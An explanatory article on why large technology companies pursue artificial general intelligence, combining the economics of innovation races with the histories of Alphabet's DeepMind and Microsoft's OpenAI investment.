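# Why Big Technology Companies Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence

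## What the companies are racing for, and why an established firm would join

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. For decades it was a research ambition at the fringe of computer science. Several of the world's largest companies, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, now name it as a goal, as do the laboratories they own or fund. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, technology companies in the US and China put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, chips and staff. Bloomberg Law's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) describes AGI as increasingly their stated aim.

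AGI is a strange investment for a profitable firm. Google's income comes largely from advertising beside search results, and Microsoft's from office software and cloud computing. A machine that answers questions directly, or does the office work itself, could undercut search and office software. The companies also disagree on what would count as success.

Since the early 1960s, economists have studied whether a dominant firm gains from inventing the successor to its own product. Their answer depends heavily on what the firm expects its rivals to do.

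### What counts as AGI

*Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence, but what is AGI* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, saw no agreement on what the term means. He uses it for AI that is at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it more commercially, as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much paid work is manual, so a system without a body might meet Hinton's definition but not OpenAI's.

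OpenAI has not always defined AGI the same way either. *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I.* (Kahn, 2020) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, describing AGI in 2019 as broad systems that do a lot of tasks at a superhuman level. That description sets a higher standard of performance but is vaguer about the range of tasks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2024 that his company's long-term goal was "full general intelligence". He listed abilities it would need, such as reasoning, planning and coding, but O'Brien reports no threshold for any of them.

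Some talk of AGI is imprecise, but one definition had legal force. O'Brien wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's commercial rights covered only technology from before that point. The standard for AGI also changes over time. Hinton thought that twenty years earlier people would happily have called GPT-4 or Google's Gemini generally intelligent.

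Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Since 2025, several firms have named it as their goal instead of AGI. It is a more ambitious goal than AGI but no easier to measure.

### Three ways to take part

A large firm can own an AGI lab, a research organisation whose stated aim is AGI. Google bought one in 2014, the London start-up DeepMind, for a reported $650 million. DeepMind had no product or revenue at the time.

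An established firm can also fund a lab by contract, as Microsoft did when it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Microsoft became the preferred partner for selling what OpenAI developed on the way to AGI, and OpenAI agreed to rent computing power only from Microsoft, so part of the money came back as cloud revenue.

A firm can also hold a minority stake in a lab while selling it computing, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The boundary between a contract and a stake is blurry, and one firm can use several of these arrangements at once, as Google does by owning DeepMind and part of Anthropic. An owner pays for all of the research and controls the results, while a firm with a contract or a stake gives up control in exchange for the chance to earn money from a lab it could not have built.

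### What an incumbent will pay, and what a newcomer will

Suppose one firm has a market to itself, and its future profits are worth 100 today. A new technology would let a second firm enter, and competition would reduce the value of each firm's future profits to 30. The newcomer would pay up to 30 for the technology. The incumbent would pay up to 70, the difference between 100 and 30, to get it first, even if it never used it.

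Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published this argument in 1982. It works because competition reduces total profit, from the monopolist's 100 to 60 for the two rivals combined. Economists call the incumbent's extra willingness to pay the efficiency effect. Georgiadis's lecture notes, *Innovation & Patents*, give the general condition. If M is the monopoly profit, D₁ the incumbent's profit after entry and D₂ the newcomer's, the incumbent will pay up to M − D₁ and the newcomer up to D₂. The incumbent therefore outbids the newcomer whenever M is greater than D₁ + D₂.

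Kenneth Arrow had reached the opposite result twenty years earlier. Suppose the new technology in the example instead makes the old product worthless and earns its owner 150. A newcomer starts from nothing, so it gains 150. A monopolist who faces no threat already earns 100, so it gains only 50. This is called the replacement effect, because the incumbent mostly replaces its own profits. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) proved that the monopolist always has the weaker incentive to develop cost-cutting inventions. The gap is widest for the most radical inventions, where it equals the monopolist's existing profit, here 100.

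Arrow's result assumes that the monopolist is the only firm able to invent in its market, while Gilbert and Newbery's assumes that the monopolist knows somebody else will take the technology if it does not. Most real firms are somewhere between these two cases, and the example can be extended to cover them. Let p be the incumbent's estimate of the chance that a rival will get the technology if the incumbent does not.

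| | Newcomer pays up to | Incumbent pays up to | Incumbent, if p = 0 | Incumbent, if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product shares the market with the old (30 each) | 30 | 70 × p | 0 | 70 |
| New product wipes out the old (150 to the winner) | 150 | 50 + 100 × p | 50 | 150 |

In the upper row the incumbent outbids the newcomer once p passes three sevenths, or about 43 per cent. In the lower row it can at most match the newcomer's bid. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, reached a similar result in a proper model of a race, where spending raises a firm's chance of success without guaranteeing it. She found that the incumbent invests less than the challenger, a result that is strongest for radical inventions. But Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this literature, notes that it is easy to construct cases where the incumbent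 invests at more than twice the challenger's rate if the old product remains a close substitute for the new one.

Nobody knows which row describes AGI, and it probably differs by product. An assistant inside a word processor adds to what Microsoft already sells, and Gilbert points out that an incumbent with an old and a new product can charge different customers different prices, while a newcomer with only the new one cannot. A chatbot that replaces the search page looks more like the lower row. In both rows, the incumbent's figure rises with p. Arrow allowed for this, since he counted a temporary monopoly that cannot keep out new inventors as closer to competition than to monopoly. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, makes it a general principle that firms innovate when they stand to gain or protect profitable sales by doing so. This applies to an incumbent whose customers can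 leave, because it has many profitable sales to protect.

The figure of 70 is too high for AI, though. According to Gilbert, the 1982 argument works only if the highest bidder is almost certain to win, the patent shuts everyone else out, there is no other way into the market, and the incumbent has no competitor in its existing product. No patent covers AGI and several labs are pursuing it, so a firm that pays may well end up sharing the market anyway. Its choice could be between 30 with the technology and almost nothing without it. That is still a reason to spend, but a weaker one than keeping a monopoly, and a firm without a monopoly can have the same reason.

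Instead of outspending everyone, an incumbent with mediocre research can take the cheaper course of letting a better lab do the work and paying for access. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the 1982 result rests on an unstated assumption that nobody can resell a patent. If firms can, whoever is better at the research wins the race and can then sell the patent. In the example, the technology is worth 30 to the newcomer and 70 to the incumbent, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. A contract with the lab or a stake in it gives the incumbent roughly this kind of access to the technology.

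### How rivals push each other

If one firm's spending raises p for another, the second firm has more reason to spend, and its spending then raises p for the first. The result is race dynamics, in which each firm's best response to its rivals' effort is to spend more or move faster, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

In a simple example, two firms split a market worth 100 evenly, and either can spend 20 to move faster. If only one does, it takes 80 of the market and keeps 60 after costs, while the other is left with 20. If both do, the split stays even and each keeps 30. Speeding up is better for a firm whether it expects its rival to hold back (60 rather than 50) or to speed up (30 rather than 20). Both therefore speed up and end with 30 each, though each would have kept 50 if neither had. The 20 could also stand for safety testing that a firm skips, a case that formal models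 of AI races cover in detail.

Races do not always run this way. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a theoretical paper from 1983, begins with two contrasting results from earlier work. Where past research does not affect the chance of success today, no firm can pull ahead, and all compete hard until one wins. Where progress is cumulative and certain, even a tiny lead can make rivals give up. Gilbert also describes later simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the leader eases off, relying on what it has learned, and the follower outspends it to catch up. AI research is plainly cumulative, which by itself would favour the leader. But luck also matters, and knowledge moves between labs when researchers change jobs, so a firm that has fallen behind has some reason to keep going.

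### Why pay for research that others can use

The bidding examples treat a technology as something one firm can own. But much of what an AGI lab produces is general knowledge, and economic theory predicts that firms will spend too little on that. Arrow argued that this happens because the results are unpredictable, other people can use them without paying, and basic research is mostly an input to more research, so its value is hard to charge for. He saw a partial remedy for the risk in large corporations, which can insure themselves by running many projects that are each small relative to revenue. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 fits that description, but industry-wide spending in the hundreds of billions fits it much less well.

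Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that a firm with many lines of business is more likely to find a use for an unexpected discovery, so broad firms have more reason to pay for basic research than narrow ones. Few companies are broader than Alphabet or Microsoft. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) thought he had drawn too sharp a line between basic research and practical work. Studying the transistor, which was invented at AT&T's Bell Labs, had persuaded him that much basic research starts from practical problems, and he named computer science among the fields where this is normal. A corporate AGI lab is therefore less unusual than the theory suggests.

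Nathan Rosenberg's 1990 paper *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* gives several reasons, according to AcaWiki's summary. Firms that can plan far ahead treat basic research as a very long-term investment. Some firms make basic findings by accident while doing applied work. Some find that taking part in a research community is the best way to keep up with it. In certain markets, such as those where the government is the only buyer, doing research shows customers that a firm is competent.

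In *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) developed a theory of how research helps firms keep up. A firm does research partly to learn from competitors and universities, and doing so builds its absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside research. They showed that when knowledge leaks easily between firms, the leaks can make firms spend more on research, since only those doing their own can use what leaks out. The standard view predicts that each firm will spend less, because others will copy the results.

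None of this requires a firm to run its own laboratory permanently, and for some decades American firms moved away from doing so. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) reports that research, as opposed to development, fell from 28 per cent of US corporate R&D in 1985 to under 20 per cent in 2015. Large firms increasingly took their inventions from universities and start-ups. The 1920s and 1930s may be a better guide to AI. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2021) found that the firms that paid for science in those decades tended to be large, close to the technological frontier and in concentrated industries, and that they did so most where American universities lagged. Universities today would struggle to match the budgets of AGI labs. DeepMind alone had administrative expenses of $746 million in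 2018, including staff and computing.

### Four motives

The most obvious motive is money. An analyst told Kahn that the race was about "capturing the next great pool of wealth in technology", and a payoff that large can justify a bet even at poor odds. OpenAI capped the returns of its first outside backers at 100 times their money. A backer with a one per cent chance of the full payout would therefore break even on average, before accounting for delay. But a firm seeking that wealth ought to insist on rights to AGI, and Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it no ownership of AGI.

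In the bidding examples, firms spend to defend their existing business. If this is the motive, a firm should spend most where a rival threatens a product it already sells, and its spending should jump after a rival's success as well as after its own breakthroughs.

AGI research also brings companies commercial side benefits before AGI is built, such as better products, cheaper computing and cloud customers. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told Kahn in 2020 that companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft cared mostly about these benefits and were not being fully open about it. If he was right, the investment could pay off even if nobody ever built AGI.

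The last motive is recruitment. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told O'Brien that many researchers would choose a well-funded institute that aims at AGI over an old-school AI institute. This makes the companies' statements hard to interpret, because a firm might announce that it is pursuing AGI either to build it or to attract researchers who want to. Amazon's head scientist for the voice assistant Alexa became its head scientist for AGI, but job titles are easy to change, so contracts and spending are better evidence of a company's aims.

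## Alphabet and DeepMind: what an AGI lab returns before AGI

Google has owned an AGI lab for longer than any other large firm, so it is the best case for testing Tenenbaum's view that companies pay for such labs mainly for their side benefits. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence. Google now has cheaper cooling, better synthetic speech, a share in a Nobel Prize and some of the best AI models in the world. But Google itself produced most of the measurements of these gains, and other parts of the company did some of the work now credited to DeepMind.

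### The purchase and the founders' conditions

Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 but would not give the price. AFP (2014) cited reports of $400 million to $500 million. City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses* puts the price at around £400 million, then about $660 million, close to the $650 million in later accounts.

Facebook had also wanted to buy DeepMind. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies held talks in 2013 but reached no deal. As in the bidding examples, an incumbent has reason to pay more when it knows a rival is interested, which helps explain the price Google paid.

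*Ego, Fear and Money* (Metz et al., 2023), a New York Times history of the AI labs, reported two of the conditions set by DeepMind's founders: no military use of its technology, and an independent board to oversee any AGI. According to 9to5Google's account of an article in 1843, The Economist's magazine, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. It was also meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property.

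On paper, then, Google bought whatever DeepMind produced on the way to AGI but gave up control of AGI itself. A buyer that mainly wanted AGI would be unlikely to have signed this contract unless it thought AGI was very distant or doubted that anyone would enforce the terms.

The second doubt would have been reasonable. Three years after the purchase, The Guardian was still asking who sat on the board and whether it had ever met, and DeepMind would not say. Metz and colleagues describe one meeting, in 2015, at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

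DeepMind's managers then tried to negotiate a more independent legal structure. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), the options included a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profit groups use. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the effort was over. Fudzilla (2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a board mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on. DeepMind had little to bargain with, since Google companies were its only customers and covered its losses.

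### Cooling and speech

Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and pumps, chillers and cooling towers use more electricity to remove it. The best settings for this equipment depend on the weather, the computing load and one another. DeepMind trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how each combination of settings would affect a building's energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid unsafe settings. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reports the result of a live test at one site. In 2018 DeepMind let a later version control the equipment directly, under human supervision, and reported average savings of about 30 per cent.

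The saving on the whole electricity bill was much smaller. In the same test, the site's overhead, meaning all the electricity that does not reach the computers, fell by 15 per cent. Google's average overhead was then about 12 per cent of what its computers used, so an average site would save about 1.6 per cent of its total electricity. Google used about 4.4 million megawatt-hours in 2014. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, saving 1.6 per cent of that would be worth roughly $3.5 million a year. DeepMind's staff alone cost £473 million in 2019, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*.

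Google measured those savings itself. Luo and colleagues (2022) tested a related system with the equipment maker Trane at two facilities and reported savings of 9 and 13 per cent. That study is only a partial check, because DeepMind staff led it too, but its smaller figures may better indicate what an ordinary building would save.

WaveNet, DeepMind's speech system, has better evidence behind it. Many synthetic voices in 2016 joined fragments of recorded speech. WaveNet instead generates the sound wave at 16,000 points per second, predicting each point from the ones before it. In *WaveNet*, van den Oord and colleagues (2016) asked listeners to rate speech samples from 1 to 5. In US English, WaveNet scored 4.21, Google's best earlier system 3.86 and recordings of a human speaker 4.55, so WaveNet closed about half of the gap between the earlier system and human speech. The test was Google's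 own, but the listeners did not know which system they were hearing.

The first version of WaveNet was far too slow to use in a product. DeepMind made it 1,000 times faster, and Google put it into the Google Assistant in October 2017. Google Cloud later sold WaveNet voices to other companies at $16 per million characters, four times the price of its standard voices. Some customers evidently thought the improvement was worth paying for, but we can't tell from the price alone how much Google earned.

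### The dispute over chip layout

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Laying one out means deciding where to put large blocks of memory and circuitry so that the wires between them are short and uncrowded. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained a system to do this by trial and error. It places one block at a time and receives a score for the finished layout, based on estimated wire length and crowding. They reported in Nature that the method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers in power use, speed and area.

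This was a project of Google Brain, Google's in-house deep-learning group. It became part of DeepMind's record only after the two merged, and DeepMind later named the method AlphaChip.

Other chip designers doubted the result. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the method using code Google had released. They compared it with commercial software and with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements. Both generally did better than Google's method. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued in *The False Dawn* (2023) that the Nature paper left out data and comparisons needed to judge it.

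Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had skipped pre-training, in which the system first practises on other chips, and had used far less computing power and older chip designs. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. Nature had attached a warning to the original paper in 2023 while it looked into the criticism. In 2024 it removed the warning and published an addendum by the original team.

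The point about pre-training is serious, because the paper's main claim was that the system improves with experience, and testing it without pre-training cannot refute that. But outsiders cannot repeat the original comparison, because it used Google's confidential chip designs. Google says it has used the method in three generations of TPU, and that on the Trillium chip the method's layouts had wires 6.2 per cent shorter than its engineers' layouts. A company would be unlikely to manufacture layouts it knew to be worse, so this is some evidence that the method works, but not that it beats the best alternative or saves much money.

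### AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs

AlphaFold has the best independent evidence of any DeepMind project. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, partly by comparing related proteins from many species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein.

Every two years, in a contest called CASP, research groups use proteins' sequences to predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

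AlphaFold has benefited science much more than it has benefited Google. DeepMind released the code and, with a European research institute, published more than 200 million predicted structures for free. Drug companies can use them without paying Alphabet, which is the problem Arrow described.

Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to earn money from drug design. In January 2024 Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that together could bring in almost $3 billion. Only $82.5 million of that was due upfront, and the rest depends on the research succeeding. In 2025 outside investors led by Thrive Capital joined Alphabet in putting $600 million into Isomorphic, which suggests that people outside Google also expect the work to make money, though their returns still depend on future drugs.

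### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Google's general-purpose Gemini models to improve computer programs. An engineer supplies a working program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini proposes changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The method works only on problems where a computer can do the scoring, but these include much of what goes on inside a data centre.

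Novikov and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that the system of that name had produced several gains at Google. When a machine runs out of memory while its processors are still partly idle, the idle capacity is wasted. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which shortened the whole training process by 1 per cent.

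Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). If recovered capacity is worth as much as new capacity, recovering 0.7 per cent of capacity is worth about $1.4 billion at that level of spending, more than twice what Google paid for DeepMind. This rough estimate assumes that Google's engineers would not have found the same improvement themselves.

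Outsiders can't check the 0.7 per cent figure, but they can check AlphaEvolve's mathematical results. One is a way to multiply certain four-by-four grids of numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs. This shows that the system can find new procedures, which makes Google's internal figures more believable.

### Gemini in Search and Cloud

The largest sums are in Google's main businesses. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 per cent to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its operating margin rose from about 24 per cent to 36 per cent.

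Investors can rely on those totals, but they do not show how much of the growth came from DeepMind. Xinhua attributes the growth to demand for AI infrastructure as well as AI products. A customer that rents Google's chips to run its own models adds to Cloud revenue without using Gemini. One such customer is Anthropic, in which Google owns a stake. The growth is also expensive. Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet's capital spending reached a record $51.4 billion in the same quarter and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion.

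Search revenue rose 12 per cent to $63.35 billion. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that AI was driving growth in the number of searches, which was growing at its fastest annual rate in five years. However, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's filing that paid clicks on ads rose 8 per cent in the quarter, compared with 11 per cent over the first nine months of the year, and that each click cost advertisers 4 per cent more. Together, these increases account for the 12 per cent rise in revenue. Paid clicks must have grown by around 12 or 13 per cent in the first half of the year, so their growth slowed while, by Pichai's account, growth in searches sped up.

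One possible explanation is that people have less need to click on anything after reading an AI answer. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15 per cent when it did not. But Pew's figures cover ordinary links, not ads, and the extra searches may instead be on subjects that few advertisers pay for.

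The main benefit to Search could be revenue that Google would have lost if Gemini had not kept people from moving to ChatGPT. That benefit does not appear in any accounts. Search revenue is still growing almost four years after ChatGPT's release, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

### What DeepMind's accounts can show

The annual accounts of DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company that Google bought, appear to show a loss-making lab that became profitable.

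| Year | Turnover (£ million) | Administrative expenses (£ million) | Profit or loss after tax (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 266 | 717 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | 44 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | 174 |

In 2019 Google also waived a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind (Thomson, 2020, *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*). The balance sheet in DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 still lists a capital contribution of £1,115 million, which is probably the same money. Without that contribution, the company's debts would exceed its assets by £559 million, even after its later profits.

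DeepMind's profits do not show that its research pays for itself, because all of its revenue comes from other Alphabet companies. They pay for its research under service agreements, and DeepMind includes a profit margin in its fees, according to its 2024 accounts. Tax rules in Britain and many other countries require companies in the same group to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would. A lab that spends £100 million and charges its parent £110 million will report a profit regardless of what its research produces.

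The 2024 figures show that DeepMind's profit has little to do with its research results. Turnover fell by £202 million, but profit rose because expenses fell by even more. According to the accounts, expenses fell because other Alphabet companies, which directly employ all of DeepMind's workforce, charged it less. Turnover went from about 10 per cent above administrative expenses in 2023 to 19 per cent above them in 2024, but nothing in the accounts suggests that DeepMind's research became twice as valuable.

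The early losses are just as hard to interpret. WaveNet was already in the Google Assistant in 2019, and DeepMind's revenue may not have reflected the lab's value to Google. The accounts do show roughly what the research cost and that Google kept paying for it through years of heavy losses. In 2025, Google was still promising in writing to cover DeepMind's obligations for at least another year.

### The merger with Google Brain

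For nine years Google had two leading AI research groups. DeepMind's stated goal was AGI. Google Brain, which began in 2011, worked more closely with Google's products, though its researchers had a lot of freedom. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT alarmed Google's management, Alphabet merged them as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. The merged group could concentrate its researchers and computing power on a single family of models, Gemini.

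DeepMind's accounts state that the merger had no effect on the British company's operations. That may be true of the legal entity, but it does not fit other descriptions of the lab. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, describes Hassabis moving researchers onto shared code and towards defined outcomes. He had used such "strike teams" at DeepMind before and took the idea from his earlier work in video-game development. The unsigned summary is weak evidence for the details, but building one very large model does require many people to work on the same code.

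The evidence that Google became more secretive is firmer. In February 2023, Dean told researchers that Google would hold back papers until it had turned the work into products, according to the Washington Post (Tiku and De Vynck, 2023). The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic (Heikkilä and Morris, 2025). DeepMind replied that its policies preserved its researchers' ability to publish.

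Google had good commercial reasons to hold back papers. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. But publishing helps a lab recruit scientists who want credit for their work. If every lab holds back its papers, hiring a rival's researchers also becomes a more important way to learn what the rival knows.

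### From missed deadlines to Gemini 4

The merger did not keep Google in front for long. Nolan (2026) reports in *Behind the exit of DeepMind’s CEO* that by August 2026 the company had missed three release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. Three DeepMind engineers told her that the lab had failed to prioritise AI coding, where OpenAI and Anthropic had pulled ahead. Jumper and two other researchers who had worked on AlphaFold had left for Anthropic. Staff were also protesting against defence contracts, twelve years after the founders had asked for a ban on military use.

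That month Hassabis handed day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, who became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and said that AGI was "close at hand", as ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) reported. Dean left the company. Engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence and that power was moving to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership, research autonomy and London base.

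Google's position improved within months. It released four new Gemini models, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Business Standard, citing the Financial Times, describes them as competing with rivals at the top of industry benchmarks. The change of leadership is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since models of this size take a long time to develop and Kavukcuoglu was already the lab's chief technology officer.

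Kavukcuoglu said in November that AGI was still DeepMind's guiding ambition and that being at the frontier was "priority zero". He credited the recent progress partly to AI models that help develop their successors. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent cut in training time was an early and modest example. If this help keeps growing, the most valuable use of a model will be to build the next one, and Google will find it harder to separate side benefits from progress towards AGI.

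### Did the gains need an AGI goal?

Between 2014 and 2023, Google owned one lab that was aiming for AGI, DeepMind, and another that was not, Google Brain. Brain's results were at least as useful to the business as DeepMind's. In 2016 its researchers helped to rebuild Google Translate with neural networks, which cut errors by about 60 per cent on average in Google's own tests. Brain researchers also helped to invent the transformer, while working mainly on translation, and started the chip-layout project. The comparison is imperfect because the two labs shared an owner and sometimes worked together, but it shows that a lab can produce very valuable general technology without an AGI goal.

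DeepMind's own early successes did not depend on the goal of AGI either. Jim Gao, who co-wrote the cooling study, was a Google data-centre engineer who had published a neural-network model of data-centre energy use in 2014, before DeepMind became involved. WaveNet and AlphaFold are specialised systems. A university group led by David Baker, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and Jumper, came close to AlphaFold's accuracy within months of seeing DeepMind present its approach. DeepMind still reached that accuracy first, but it needed years of funding for a problem with no obvious payoff for Google, which an ordinary applied lab might not have received.

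AlphaEvolve and Gemini are different because they depend on models that can do many kinds of work. A company that only wanted cheaper cooling or a better voice would not have built such a model. But a company could want general models without believing in AGI. Once ChatGPT had shown that people would use them, Google needed a competitive model to protect Search.

The goal of building AGI probably had its largest effect on who worked at DeepMind. Its founders wanted to build AGI and negotiated over who would control it before they agreed to sell the company. They are unlikely to have joined Google to work on data-centre cooling. An applied lab with different people could have produced most of what Google gained from DeepMind before 2023, but Google could not have hired these researchers without accepting their goal.

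## Microsoft and OpenAI: buying a place in the race by contract

Google owned DeepMind and could eventually merge it with its other AI researchers. Microsoft never bought OpenAI, but paid for a licence and a share of the proceeds under a contract that the two companies have rewritten several times. Microsoft's reasons are easier to study than Google's because two lawsuits revealed emails and board papers from the years when Microsoft executives were still arguing about whether to invest.

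### Kevin Scott's email

On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent a long email to Satya Nadella, its chief executive, and Bill Gates, its co-founder. The email became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, as Confino (2024) reported in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*. The public version of Scott and Nadella's exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), is heavily redacted, but the main argument is readable.

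Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing to build the best game-playing systems. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. He was interested in the scale of the labs' ambition, which was driving the design of data centres, chips, networks, compilers and programming tools. A lab with a very large goal had to improve its computing at every level, and its owner could then use that computing for ordinary products.

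His main example was BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018. Even with the design, Microsoft needed about six months to train the larger version because its infrastructure was not good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that. Scott reckoned this gave Google a year to put BERT into products and start on something bigger. He could already see the results in a 10-percentage-point jump in one measure of how well Google Search answered questions, and in Gmail's auto-complete, which was "getting scarily good". Microsoft had capable people in Bing and in its vision and speech groups, but their core deep-learning teams were very small. Scott thought the company was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

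Nadella replied the same day and copied Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. He said the email explained why he wanted to "do this", meaning the OpenAI investment.

Scott was arguing for a deal, so he had some reason to exaggerate the gap. But a chief technology officer is unlikely to invent a six-month failure by his own company. The failure is a good example of absorptive capacity. Google had published how BERT worked, but Microsoft could not quickly use the information because it had not done enough of this kind of work itself. In the readable passages, Scott worries about search, email and the computing behind them, and says nothing about AGI.

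### What the Musk exhibits add

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Microsoft over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit mission. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. They are a partial record because Musk's side chose the exhibits to support his claims. But they cover the years before Scott's email and show that Microsoft nearly lost interest.

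OpenAI launched in December 2015 with Amazon's cloud business among its donors. Within hours, Nadella asked his staff, "Did we get called to participate?" In 2016, Microsoft won OpenAI as a customer by selling it $60 million of computing for $10 million. An internal presentation from that August listed what Microsoft hoped to get in return, including a better reputation in AI and new developers for Azure, its cloud service.

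In August 2017 Sam Altman asked for much more, about $300 million of computing at list prices, to build a system that could beat professional teams at the video game Dota 2. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) quotes the discussion that followed. Nadella could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, feared that OpenAI would move to Amazon and produce a big innovation there.

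Sherwood News reads the emails as showing that Microsoft wanted to keep OpenAI away from Amazon. Microsoft did want that, but not enough to spend a few hundred million dollars on a prominent customer in 2017. Zander said the cost made the project a non-starter, and OpenAI took it to Google instead. Yet in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

Microsoft chose OpenAI partly because it had moved towards large language models, which Nadella and Scott judged more promising than other approaches, and had set up a company that could take outside investment. Microsoft also wanted to catch up with Google. In June 2019 Scott and Hood sent Microsoft's board a confidential memo asking it to approve the $1 billion. According to GeekWire, Scott warned that Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead, that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results, and that building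 a programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" for Azure, meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure it had to build. Within six months of the deal the companies had built a supercomputer together, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Not everyone agreed; Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft to "just do our own". Hood pointed out that the cap on investors' profits was larger than the value of 90 per cent of public companies, so it hardly limited those profits. She expected most of the money to come from OpenAI's spending on Azure.

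When the companies announced the deal, Altman called AGI the most important technology in human history. The private arguments that GeekWire quotes from Scott and Hood would have made sense even if AGI never arrived. They support Tenenbaum's view that side benefits mattered most, but they also show Microsoft responding to a rival's progress. The two motives are hard to separate in these documents, since Microsoft wanted better infrastructure because Google already had it.

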